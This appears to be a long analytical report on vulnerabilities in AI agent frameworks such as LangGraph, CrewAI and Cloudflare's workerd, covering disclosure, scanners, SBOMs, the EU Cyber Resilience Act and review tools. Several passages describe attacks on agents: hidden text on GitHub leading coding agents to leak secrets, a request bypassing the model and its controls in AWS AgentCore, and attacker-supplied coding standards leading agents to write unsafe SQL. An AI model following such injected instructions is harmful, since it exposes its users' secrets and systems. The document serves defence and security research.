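A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the maintainers, so that attackers don't learn of it before a fix exists. The Node.js project, which makes a widely used program for running JavaScript on servers, publishes its procedure for the next steps. The maintainers work out which versions have the flaw, look for similar mistakes and prepare fixes. They keep the fixes out of the public repository, where anyone could compare the old and new code and work out what the flaw was. They request a CVE and choose a date for the announcement, typically 72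 hours after they receive the CVE. On that date they notify a mailing list, publish the code and release new builds, and within six hours they post the advisory on their blog.

LangChain released its LangGraph fixes one at a time. The SQLite fix came out 21 days after Porat's report, the Redis fix after 93 days and the msgpack fix after 106. Porat published his full explanation on 11 June 2026, fourteen weeks after the last fix. Fixing SQLite first was sensible because it broke the attack chain, but Python teams had to upgrade in December for the SQLite fix and again in March for the msgpack fix.

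After maintainers release a fix, a developer still has to change the pinned version, run the tests, build a new server image and deploy it. Python loads a library into memory when a program starts, so replacing the files on disk doesn't repair a running agent until someone restarts it. If the new version causes an unrelated problem and the team goes back to the old image, the flaw returns.

### What a dependency scanner compares

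Few teams read every advisory, so most rely on a dependency scanner to tell them when to upgrade. The scanner first lists a project's packages, usually from the lockfile, with the registry, exact name and version of each. It then looks up each name in a database of advisories and checks whether the version falls in the affected range. For LangGraph's SQLite flaw, the relevant part of an entry amounts to this:

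```
registry:  PyPI
package:   langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite
affected:  every version before 3.0.1
fixed in:  3.0.1
```

If the shop's lockfile contains version 3.0.0, the scanner raises an alert, even if no outsider can choose a search filter. The scanner compares only package names and version numbers, and doesn't check how the shop uses the package. So it also can't detect whether a team that installed LangGraph's msgpack fix turned on strict mode as well.

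Advisories do little to help teams sort these alerts. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories that refer to language-model components. The records have fields for the package, version range, severity and type of coding mistake, but none for whether a model's output can trigger the flaw. For example, GitHub correctly classes a flaw in the package `spacy-llm` as code injection, but the structured record doesn't show that the attack runs through prompt templates and text the model generates. A team that wants to start with the flaws a chat customer could reach has to read each description.

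The scanner also depends on timely updates to the database. Shifat and colleagues cite research by Segal and others, who found that GitHub's review process can delay the information teams need.

### Copies, forks and hidden components

Suppose a developer at the shop copied LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer into the shop's own code to change one line. The copy has the same flaw, but it isn't listed in the lockfile as a package, so a scanner that checks the lockfile would miss it. Upgrading LangGraph wouldn't fix the copy either.

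Because a fork has a different name from the original, an advisory for Microsoft's AutoGen package won't alert users of AG2's fork, even if the same old flaw remains in both. Somebody also has to apply the fix to the fork by hand.

A customer using a finished product may have no lockfile to scan. Some scanners can find a copy of LangGraph inside a container image if the vendor installed it in the normal way, but they may miss a copy that the vendor bundled into a single program. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the customer has nothing to scan.

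Tools that examine code can find some of these copies, and Shifat and colleagues consider them an important complement to advisory records. Only someone who has the code can use them, which again excludes the buyer of a hosted agent.

### How long agents stay on old versions

Figures for agent projects are hard to find. The nearest ones cover Python packages in general. Shifat and colleagues cite a study by Alfadel and others of 1,396 vulnerability reports in 698 packages. The flaws often took more than three years to surface, and more than half had no fix when they became public. These figures measure how quickly maintainers find and repair flaws, but not how quickly users upgrade afterwards.

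Continuing downloads of LangChain 0.1.11 show that automated systems still install a very old version, but not whether any of those systems runs a live agent. VulnCheck's scans are better evidence because they found hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers running. But the scans cover only servers reachable from the public internet, and a scan on one day can't show how long each server had gone without the fix.

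A researcher could measure the delay in adopting a fix by recording when public GitHub projects, such as the 5,399 that Wang and colleagues collected, updated their lockfiles to a fixed version. This would miss agents that companies keep private. It also wouldn't show when an agent was redeployed, which can be weeks after the lockfile changes.

### Two shops with the same flaw

Two shops might have support agents that contain the same vulnerable SQLite checkpointer. One wrote and runs its own agent, while the other bought its agent from a vendor that doesn't disclose the framework.

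| Task | Shop that runs its own agent | Shop that buys its agent |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the flaw | Its scanner matches the advisory to the lockfile | Only the vendor can connect the advisory to the product |
| Judge the danger | Its developers check whether outsiders can choose filter keys | It can ask the vendor |
| Block attacks before the fix | Restrict the search page or turn it off | Turn the agent off or withdraw its access to data |
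| Install the fix | Its developers upgrade, test and redeploy | The vendor does it, or supplies an update for the shop to install |
| Look for past attacks | Search its own logs | Depends on which logs the vendor keeps and shares |

A business that buys an agent is less informed at every step than one that builds its own, but it may still get the fix sooner. A vendor that hosts an agent for a thousand businesses can fix it for all of them in one afternoon. If each business ran its own agent, some would never read the advisory.

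Amazon Web Services (AWS) has disclosed flaws of both kinds. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) concerns AgentCore harness, a hosted service that runs the agent loop for customers. The loop could run a tool call already present in the last message of a request, which let a logged-in user bypass the model and the security controls around it. The attacker could use only the tools the customer had set up. AWS added a check on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Its bulletin, published on 4 August 2026, lists the service as vulnerable before 31 July.

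AWS also publishes a Python library for building agents on AgentCore, and developers have to upgrade that themselves. In June, AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) described a flaw in the library's `install_packages()` function, which relied on an incomplete blocklist to check package names before putting them into a command. Five weeks later, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) described a flaw in the same function. It affects every version before 1.18.1, so a team that last upgraded in June probably needed to upgrade again. In both cases the attacker's commands would have run inside AWS's code sandbox, which limits the damage.

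The bulletin for the hosted service was worth publishing even though the fix was automatic. A customer who knows the dates and form of the attack can search old logs for requests that ended in a tool call and check what those tools did.

### What each shop can demand

The shop with its own agent can demand little from the framework's developers, because open-source licences normally supply software as is, without a warranty. The shop can read the code and write its own fix, or pay the framework's maker or another company for support. If it also uses the maker's hosting, it has a contract for that service and can negotiate its terms.

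The other shop depends entirely on its contract. Its most useful request is an SBOM with every release, so that it can run its own scanner on the vendor's list of components. It should also ask the vendor to state, within a fixed number of days, whether a serious flaw in a listed component affects the product. Kentico's notice about Semantic Kernel shows why the shop needs both. An SBOM alone would have triggered an alert for a critical flaw, but Kentico rated the flaw 0 for its customers.

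The contract can set deadlines for repairs and require the vendor to keep logs and share them after an attack. It can also require the vendor to say when the product was vulnerable, as AWS did.

An SBOM can also leave out components that an agent uses. A vendor may change a hosted agent several times a week, so a list from the day the contract was signed soon goes out of date. A list of only direct dependencies omits LiteLLM if another library brought it in. Copied code appears only if the vendor knows about it and adds it, and the list normally won't cover a tool server that another company runs.

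A small company may have to accept the vendor's standard contract, but before buying it can still ask which framework the agent uses and how the vendor would notify customers of a flaw in that framework. A vendor that can't name the framework probably can't tell which security advisories apply to its product.

### Fixes that never received a CVE

Scanners and contracts work much better when a flaw has a public identifier. Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare each fixed flaws that Porat and Tal found, but did not issue identifiers for them.

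| Software | Reason for issuing no CVE | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Not generally available when the researchers reported the flaw | No CVE on 6 August 2026 |
| Google ADK | None reported; Google at first disputed the finding | No CVE on 6 August 2026; CVE-2026-4810 covers a similar flaw |
| Cloudflare's Workers runtime | Project policy, according to Tal | No CVE when Tal spoke to Claroty after Black Hat |

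There is no later report of an identifier for any of the three.

Microsoft's reason has some merit, and morphic accepts that a flaw in a preview is not evidence of wide use in live products. But developers could install the preview, and Microsoft had been directing users of its older frameworks towards it since October 2025. A team that built a trial agent on a preview version and left it running would get no alert about the saved-session flaw. Teams on version 1.0 or later are probably safe, but without an advisory they have no official list of fixed versions to check.

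ADK users have a partial substitute, because their scanners should warn them about CVE-2026-4810 and the upgrade for it changes the same builder. Nobody has confirmed that the upgrade also fully fixes the problem Porat and Tal found with the hidden assistant.

Scanners can report a flaw that has no CVE, as morphic points out, because they also draw on vendors' advisories and their makers' own research. In May, for example, Aikido (2026) gave its own number to a use-after-free bug in Cloudflare's runtime before any CVE existed, so its customers could learn of the bug from their scanner. But without a shared CVE, someone has to work out that Aikido's entry and another company's describe the same flaw.

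Other vendors have made similar decisions about agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* covers attacks in which text on GitHub made coding agents leak secrets. Anthropic paid $100 and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub paid $500, according to morphic, and none of the three findings had a CVE or an advisory at the time. The Next Web describes prompt injection as a grey area for disclosure, because the model's behaviour is partly at fault and the available remedies are incomplete. The flaws in Microsoft Agent Framework, ADK and Cloudflare's runtime were mistakes in ordinary code, and each fix could be tied to a version number, so that explanation doesn't apply to them.

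### Cloudflare's shared runtime

Cloudflare Workers runs small programs for many customers on the same machines. Its runtime, workerd, executes each customer's JavaScript and is supposed to isolate it from other customers' code. Porat and Tal started with Cloudflare's Code Mode and found the flaws in workerd underneath it. Tal told Claroty that an attacker could "pretty much get any secret from any tenant" just by sending JavaScript to a Worker, which is how the service is normally used.

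Cloudflare's *Security model* helps explain how one process can hold several customers' secrets. The first request a process receives for a Worker includes the key that unlocks that Worker's code and secrets. A separate supervisor prevents the process from reading the configuration of Workers it isn't meant to run. If the supervisor worked, an attacker would have reached only the customers whose Workers were already in the compromised process. That is narrower than "any tenant", although an attacker could have repeated the attack on other machines. It is unclear from Tal's short account which of these he meant.

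Cloudflare confirmed two findings as critical and paid bounties that Tal called generous. After some argument, it told the researchers that the project's policy was not to issue CVEs or advisories. Tal replied that this was the wrong decision because anyone can install workerd from npm and host it themselves. Someone who had pinned the January version would never learn about the critical flaws from a scanner, and Tal said the release notes didn't mention them either. He cared less about a CVE than about having some advisory that tools could read.

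The number of people this affects is unclear. Cloudflare's *workerd* page on npm showed about 1.5 million weekly downloads in July 2025, but many copies are probably installed with Cloudflare's developer tools and run only the developer's own code. The people at risk are those who host strangers' programs. Tal dated the repaired version to 16 or 19 June 2026, so they would be safest with a version released after 19 June.

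In its defence, Cloudflare could cite workerd's README, which warns that workerd "is not a hardened sandbox" and that anyone running possibly malicious code must run it inside something stronger, such as a virtual machine. A host that followed this advice has a second barrier, but workerd was the only barrier between any customers sharing a virtual machine. Cloudflare also asks people to report any bug that lets code break out of workerd, so it does treat such escapes as bugs.

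The stated policy is also hard to reconcile with what Cloudflare did in 2023. stack.watch's *CloudFlare Workerd* describes CVE-2023-2512, a miscalculation that an attacker could exploit only on a machine able to give one process 160 GB of memory. It was never exploitable on Cloudflare's own service. Cloudflare still published an advisory, the step Tal wanted it to take for two critical bugs. NVD's *CVE-2023-2512* links to that advisory, and GitLab turned it into a record that covers every npm version before 1.20230419.0. The policy may be newer than the advisory, but Tal's account of it is the only one.

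Other sandbox makers use different criteria for assigning CVEs. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* excludes, by default, flaws whose effects stay inside one sandbox, because the project's main concern is code that escapes. That exclusion would not cover a flaw that exposes one customer's secrets to another.

Cloudflare does disclose some of these failures. In September, Cloudflare (2026) described in a blog post a different flaw, in its Containers service, that could expose data left on a disk by a previous customer's program. Researchers at the company Accomplish had found it. Scanners won't alert customers because of a blog post, but customers can at least read it and decide whether to replace their keys.

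### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union is giving vendors less discretion over disclosure. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU. Under the text adopted in 2024, manufacturers' reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

Under Article 14, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. Article 14 also covers products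 put on the market before December 2027.

Only exploitation triggers this duty, so it would not have forced Cloudflare or LangChain to report flaws that only researchers were known to have used. Severe incidents, which include events that put malicious code into a product or its users' systems, have the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, with a final report due a month after the notification. A vendor that shipped the November stealer inside a commercial agent would therefore have had 24 hours to send its first warning.

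From December 2027 the manufacturer also has to:

- draw up an SBOM that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies;
- take due care when choosing components, including free ones, and report any flaw it finds in a component to that component's maintainer;
- provide security updates for a support period of at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time than that;
- publish information about each vulnerability it has fixed once the update is available, with a short delay allowed where publication would put users at greater risk.

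The last duty is the one that concerns silent fixes, and it applies whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw. The SBOM duty will help buyers less than they might expect, because regulators can ask to see the SBOM but the manufacturer doesn't have to publish it or give it to customers. The shop that buys its agent will still need a contract clause to get it.

The Act may not cover that shop's agent. The Act includes a manufacturer's remote servers when a product needs them for one of its functions, as when a phone app relies on the vendor's agent. Services that customers use only through a website generally fall outside the Act, and many support agents are sold that way.

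Free software is also outside the Act, unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. The Act sets lighter duties for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use but aren't its manufacturer. A steward must adopt a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it takes part in development, report exploited vulnerabilities, but it can't be fined. These duties are in Article 24, which isn't one of the provisions that start early, so by the Act's wording they begin in December 2027.

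Companies such as LangChain and CrewAI give away a framework and sell services around it. Their duties for the free framework depend on whether they make money from the framework itself. A vendor that sells an installable agent, however, is responsible for the whole product, including any free framework it built on.

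## What security review has examined and what it has missed

Laws and contracts can make a vendor fix or report a flaw only after somebody has found it. LangChain is one of the most downloaded agent frameworks, yet its mistake with `lc` keys went unnoticed for two and a half years. During that time, its maintainers tested it, outside researchers reported flaws in it and academics catalogued its bugs, but they were mostly looking at other parts of the code or for other kinds of mistake.

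### Six kinds of review

| Kind of review | How it works | What it finds best | What it often misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' tests | A program runs the code after each change and compares the results with the expected ones | Crashes and wrong results | Code that does its job but can also do something dangerous |
| Bug bounty | The maker pays outsiders for each valid report | Flaws that fit the rules and repay the effort | Components that the rules exclude |
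| Outside research | A researcher picks a target and studies it, sometimes for months | Attacks that combine several steps | Anything the researcher didn't pick |
| Commissioned audit | A maker or customer pays specialists to examine agreed components for an agreed time | Flaws anywhere in the agreed components | Later versions and other components |
| Static analysis | A tool reads source code without running it and traces data to dangerous functions | Known patterns, across thousands of projects | Routes that the tool doesn't recognise |
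| AI-driven bug finding | A language model reads code and proposes attacks, and may also test them | Flaws that take several steps to trigger | Different flaws on different runs |

Bounty rules influence what outsiders study. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a developer of LlamaIndex, a framework for searching documents. The developer was answering a report that a user could prompt the model to delete a database table through LlamaIndex's tool for turning questions into SQL. The developer replied that such a tool would always have exploits, and that SQL vulnerabilities were "generally not eligible for bounty or CVE". The rule is defensible for a tool whose purpose is to run the model's SQL, but it gives researchers less reason to examine LlamaIndex's other database code.

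Tal told Claroty that he and Porat had "audited" the frameworks, but their study was outside research. They chose the targets themselves, and the makers paid them only afterwards, through bounties. Customers who receive a commissioned audit report should check which version, components and settings the auditors examined, and which findings the maker left open. A team that uses SQLite, for example, would learn little from an audit of LangGraph with the PostgreSQL checkpointer.

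### What ordinary testing finds

Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Characterization Study of Bugs in LLM Agent Workflow Orchestration Frameworks*, studied what maintainers normally fix. They read 1,577 bug fixes in LangChain, LlamaIndex and Haystack (a framework that passes data through a fixed series of steps) and identified 1,026 separate bugs. Faulty logic caused 38% of them and misuse of programming interfaces about 25%. The most common symptoms were crashes (32%) and features that ran but did the wrong thing (31%).

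Their classification has nine causes and six symptoms, none of which concerns security. Some of the 1,026 bugs may have been exploitable, but the categories don't distinguish those from harmless ones.

LangGraph's msgpack loader was meant to call a named function with a stored argument, and it did that correctly, so it would have passed most ordinary tests. To catch the flaw, a developer would have needed a test that loads data no legitimate program would save and checks that the loader rejects it.

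*Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) comes close to recommending such a test. It covers 5,669 bug reports from AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT, a framework for agents that write software. Parsing and serialization caused more of these bugs than of those in libraries for training neural networks, so the study recommends more testing at serialization boundaries. The study was about reliability, but LangGrinch and the loading flaws in LangGraph occurred at these same boundaries.

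A third study, *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026), examines 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks, including CrewAI and AutoGen. All three studies start from bugs that somebody noticed while using or developing the software. Ordinary users rarely report a flaw that only an attacker would trigger.

Xue and colleagues also sorted the bugs by component, and the part that loads, converts and searches documents had 408 of the 1,026, more than any other. Most of those bugs are probably not exploitable, but this part also opens files written by strangers, so it may be a good place for reviewers to look next.

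### Known flaws and their repairs

Shen and colleagues studied security flaws instead of ordinary bugs. They collected 221 vulnerabilities in the 50 agent projects with the most stars on GitHub, using the CVE list, the projects' own advisories and GitHub issues. The issues let them include flaws that developers had fixed without announcing them. They call the projects "apps", but the 50 include LangChain and LlamaIndex, so their totals mix flaws in frameworks with flaws in finished applications.

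Developers acted on 133 of the 221 flaws within 60 days, and the median time to a repair was 11 days. They did nothing about 62. Of the 159 flaws they tried to repair, 43 were still exploitable. In 24 of those cases the developers had added a filter that attackers could get around, and in 17 they had only published a warning or moved the code into an experimental package.

A reviewer can therefore find working attacks just by testing old fixes, as researchers did twice with PALChain. During that episode, a LangChain developer renamed a proposed fix because he no longer thought he could claim it prevented arbitrary code execution. He wrote that a filter that lists forbidden code rather than permitted code can never guarantee safety.

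Shifat and colleagues examined 295 GitHub advisories from a later period, January 2025 to January 2026. The advisories cover 133 packages, of which 84 exist mainly to run or coordinate language models. The most common mistakes were code injection (24 advisories), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialization (22), and they found no new type of coding mistake specific to language models. This helps anyone who wants to commission a review, because specialists in ordinary web software already know what to look for.

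The study is limited as a survey of frameworks because it selected advisories by keyword, which brought in model servers such as vLLM and some packages that have little to do with language models. It also includes only flaws that somebody found and a maintainer published.

### Tools that scan agents

A reviewer of the shop's agent would check whether `issue_refund` compares the amount with the price of the order, while a reviewer of LangGraph would check whether a saved record can choose which function to call. Most of the new analysis tools do the first kind of review.

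AgentFlow, built by Wang and colleagues, traces whether text from a prompt can reach a sensitive tool, such as one that sends email or runs commands. *Agent Audit* describes a tool that also checks configuration files for exposed keys and for tool servers with too many permissions. Both tools analyze source code without running the agent.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, describe a tool that relies on a language model for much of its work. AgentLens maps an agent's components, marks possible weaknesses and existing defences on the map, and looks for routes from outside input to a dangerous operation. For each route, the model writes an attack and a realistic conversation of up to five turns to deliver it. AgentLens then runs the conversation against the real agent and checks whether it causes harm. Human experts review the findings.

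| Tool | What researchers ran it on | What it found | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 5,399 Python projects built on five frameworks | Possible risks in 238 projects | The authors rejected 27 of 100 reports they checked, and found 9 missed risks in 100 agents it had not reported |
| Agent Audit | 22 samples with 42 known flaws | 40 flaws | 2 missed, 6 false alarms |
| Agent Audit | Langflow and the coding agent Aider | 0 and 3 confirmed flaws | AgentLens found 11 and 8 in the same programs |
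| AgentLens | Five open-source coding agents | 44 confirmed flaws | 26 of its 70 suspected routes led to no confirmed flaw |
| AgentLens | 20 known flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source agent | 15 flaws | 5 missed |

AgentFlow is more accurate than its 27 rejected reports make it look. In 25 of them, the route from prompt to tool existed, but the report was rejected because the tool was judged harmless. Thirteen of those tools could read local files but not change them. LangChain's prompt loader received a CVE for letting an attacker read files, so a stricter reviewer might have accepted some of the 13. If all 13 were accepted, AgentFlow would have been right in 86 cases out of 100 instead of 73.

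Agent Audit's two results are harder to reconcile. Its developers tested it on samples whose flaws they already knew, while Lv and colleagues counted only flaws they could confirm in a real program. Lv and colleagues report that Agent Audit raised many false alarms, for instance over dummy keys in test files. They also built the competing tool, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

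Real programs are difficult to test. AgentFuzz, an older tool that sends test messages to a running agent, identified 171 chains of function calls in Aider that ended in a dangerous function. After Lv and colleagues removed the chains that an attacker couldn't use, AgentFuzz wrote 30 test messages for the rest, but none reached its target.

A clean result from any of these tools is weak evidence that the underlying framework is secure. AgentFlow has rules for what each framework construct is supposed to do, but it doesn't check the library's code for other behaviour. It could find nothing wrong with the shop's agent even if LangGraph's loader ran an attacker's command. The closest things to frameworks that Lv and colleagues scanned were Langflow and MetaGPT, which is one of the five coding agents. Their method runs a program and looks for harm, so it could in principle work on LangGraph,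 but someone would first have to build an agent that uses the component being tested.

### Prompt injection benchmarks and OWASP's list

In a typical prompt injection benchmark, researchers give an agent a task, hide an attacker's instruction in an email or web page, and record whether the model follows it. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed three such benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ASB, and found that they mostly stop at the model's decision and rarely examine what happens in the software behind it. For the shop, such a benchmark could show that the model ignores a hidden instruction to call `issue_refund`, but not whether the PDF reader runs an attacker's code when it opens the attachment.

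Gasmi and colleagues' own experiment went somewhat further, running 3,250 attack scenarios on seven models and combining prompt injection with software attacks such as malformed JSON. Attacks that chained several steps succeeded 91% to 96% of the time. But the experiment compared two ways of connecting a model to tools, ordinary function calling and MCP, so its results don't show whether CrewAI or ADK parses a tool call safely.

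The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published by a foundation that produces security guidance, includes risks such as tool misuse, unexpected code execution and privilege abuse. It lists categories of risk without specifying tests, so whether reviewers examine framework code depends on how they apply it. Lv and colleagues turned the list into ten sets of instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which then searched source code for each risk. Reviewers could use the same instructions to check the code that loads a framework's saved state.

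*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the list to examine a record of what an agent did. Each of the paper's rules starts from a suspicious step and traces back to where the hostile data came in and forward to the harm it caused. The paper tests the rules in OpenClaw on four attack scenarios that together cover all ten risks. Much of the record consists of the agent's goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. When a forged checkpoint runs a command, the agent hasn't decided anything, so an auditor relying on this record would probably miss the attack.

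Shifat and colleagues used an earlier OWASP list, which covers language-model applications in general, to classify a sample of 100 advisories. They put 44 under supply chain risk, 20 under excessive agency and 18 under prompt injection, and 37 fit more than one category. For the shop, an unsafe deserialization bug in LangGraph is a supply chain risk because the code comes from a supplier. That label helps the shop decide whom to contact, but a reviewer needs to know the underlying mistake.

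### Whether the area was neglected

Tal told Claroty that he and Porat suspected security researchers had "underserved" agent frameworks, and that they found very little earlier work. But Porat's post on LangGraph describes significant community research into the framework's security in November and December 2025, and credits other researchers with independently finding both flaws in the attack chain that starts from the SQLite checkpointer.

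Both accounts can be true if few people looked at the code before late 2025 and then several did at once. LangGraph's advisories of the preceding weeks, on the long-term store and the JSON loader, gave anyone who read them a good reason to examine the neighbouring code.

This affects what we can infer from the rediscoveries about LangGraph today. Other researchers had found two of the three flaws that Porat reported, and when separate teams keep finding the same flaws, few others that are as easy to find are likely to remain. But if all of them were following the same advisories, they would have found the same two flaws however many there were elsewhere in the library. I therefore find the rediscoveries mildly reassuring about the checkpointers, but not about the rest of the library.

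Shen and colleagues' data allow a better test of Tal's claim. Their study, presented in November 2025, covered 221 known flaws in 50 popular projects, so people had not neglected agent software as a whole. But 95 of those flaws were in user interfaces and 68 in tools, compared with seven in the code that parses a model's replies. Only three were unsafe deserialization, which Porat and Tal later reported in several frameworks. Tal's claim is therefore well supported for saved state and parsing, but weaker for tools that run code, where LangChain had CVEs from 2023 onward.

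### Findings by framework and component

The table sorts published findings by the part of the framework they affect. For parts marked "Not checked", reviewers may have published work that the table doesn't cover, or nobody may have looked.

| Framework | Saved state | Tool calls | File and web readers | Development servers | Release process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | LangGrinch | PALChain and similar components | Prompt loader, sitemap loader | Not checked | Not checked |
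| LangGraph | JSON and msgpack loading, SQLite and Redis filters | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| CrewAI | Not checked | Code Interpreter Tool | PDF reader, JSON loader, web addresses | Not checked | Not checked |
| ADK | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Development assistant, Visual Builder | Agents that maintain the repository |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Saved sessions (no CVE) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Poisoned releases in November 2026 |
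| Semantic Kernel | Not checked | Search filter, file download and upload | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| AutoGen | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | AutoJack, in AutoGen Studio | Not checked |

A filled cell means at least one flaw was recorded, not that there was a full review. Microsoft's findings on Semantic Kernel's hotel search, for example, provide little information about the framework's other tools.

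Shen and colleagues describe LangChain's sitemap loader, which copies a website into an agent's document store by following the site's own list of pages. Whoever controls the list can add an address inside the network of the company running the agent, and the loader will fetch that page and store it for users to search. If the list includes itself, the loader reads it endlessly.

Teams can use the columns to decide what to check in their own frameworks. LangChain, LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework all had similar flaws in how they reloaded saved state, so a team that uses CrewAI or ADK has good reason to find out how its framework reloads it.

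### Code that reviewers tend to skip

Both static analysers work on Python, but LangChain and LangGraph also have JavaScript versions. The two versions of a framework can share a mistake, as LangChain's did with LangGrinch, or have flaws of their own, as with LangGraph's Redis checkpointer. In Shifat and colleagues' set, about 77% of the 96 advisories for npm (JavaScript) packages are rated high or critical, compared with 62% of the 162 for PyPI (Python) packages. JavaScript packages may have worse flaws, or people may look at them less closely and report only the worst.

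Optional integrations get less attention than the core because each has fewer users. LlamaIndex can store documents in the DuckDB database, and the search function in that integration pasted the user's text into an SQL query (CVE-2024-11958). In many databases, an attacker could use this flaw to read or damage data. DuckDB can also write files and install extensions, including a community extension that runs operating system commands. Shen and colleagues describe how an attacker could use these features to take full control of the server from a search box.

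A reviewer looking only at LlamaIndex might have rated this an ordinary SQL injection, while one looking only at DuckDB would have seen features working as designed. The two flaws in the LangGraph chain were in separate packages and also looked less serious individually than together.

Reviewing pre-release code is unusually worthwhile but poorly rewarded. The maker can still redesign the code easily, as Microsoft did with Agent Framework's saved state, but a finding may earn no CVE or bounty. The code may also change before a researcher has finished studying it.

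### Why CVE counts don't rank frameworks

Lv and colleagues' results show that CVE counts can differ greatly from the number of flaws. AgentLens confirmed 12 flaws in the coding agent Goose, more than in any of the other four agents, and ten in Roo-Code. So far, Roo-Code has five CVEs from this work and Goose has none. Ranking the agents by these CVEs would put Goose among the safest. The gap may close as more of the findings become public.

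Popularity also raises the number of reported flaws, because researchers prefer widely used targets. Shen and colleagues chose their 50 projects by number of stars, and bounty hunters have similar reasons to start with LangChain. A company that publishes advisories, as LangChain did for Porat's findings, also looks worse than one that fixes flaws without CVEs.

Dividing by the number of users doesn't solve the problem. The next table divides AgentFlow's results this way. Those results concern mistakes in applications, not in the frameworks themselves.

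| Framework | Projects scanned | Projects flagged | Share flagged | Framework constructs AgentFlow recognises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | 3,823 | 133 | 3.5% | 27 |
| CrewAI | 947 | 10 | 1.1% | 15 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 442 | 63 | 14.3% | 48 |
| LlamaIndex | 146 | 27 | 18.5% | 22 |
| Semantic Kernel | 41 | 5 | 12.2% | 31 |

LangChain and LangGraph have the most flagged projects but one of the lowest shares. CrewAI has the lowest share, but AgentFlow recognises the fewest CrewAI constructs, so it may miss more there. The Semantic Kernel figure is based on five projects.

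A team choosing a framework would learn more from how its maker handled particular vulnerability reports. The team can look up how long a fix took, whether an advisory named the fixed version, and whether the fix was on by default.

### AI bug finding and maintainers' time

Tal accepts that AI models can now find and fix vulnerabilities very quickly, and calls this the optimistic part of the story. But he told Claroty that the process needs "a lot of human maintainer attention", and that he and Porat had so far seen it at work in almost none of the projects they examined. He expects most important projects to take one to three years to adopt it.

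Finding flaws already takes less time than fixing them. AgentLens took about 40 minutes per coding agent and found its 44 flaws in under three and a half hours of running time, not counting the experts' review. LangGraph's maintainers took more than three months to release the last of their fixes for Porat's three flaws.

The method around the model made a large difference in this test. Lv and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.6, the model inside AgentLens, to find the 20 known OpenClaw flaws by itself. In three attempts it found zero, two and two, while AgentLens found 15. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so a model working alone would probably do better today, and maintainers can expect more reports as a result.

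Some of those reports will take judgement to sort. Two of the CVEs from AgentLens concern coding agents that wrote unsafe SQL after reading a coding standard an attacker had supplied. LangChain would probably reject a similar report under its rules on prompt injection, but somebody would still have to read it, reproduce it and explain the decision.

AI models can also write fixes, which should speed up work on simple mistakes such as an unescaped filter key. They help less when a fix requires choosing between safety and compatibility, as LangGraph's strict mode did.

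Attackers can use the same tools on old versions, and they don't have to agree on a fix with anyone. A project with few maintainers could therefore be worse off for a while, because it would have more known flaws but no extra time to fix them.

Maintainers could get more from these tools by using them to run automated attacks on each proposed fix before release. This could catch some incomplete filters, like those Shen and colleagues found, without adding to the queue of outside reports.
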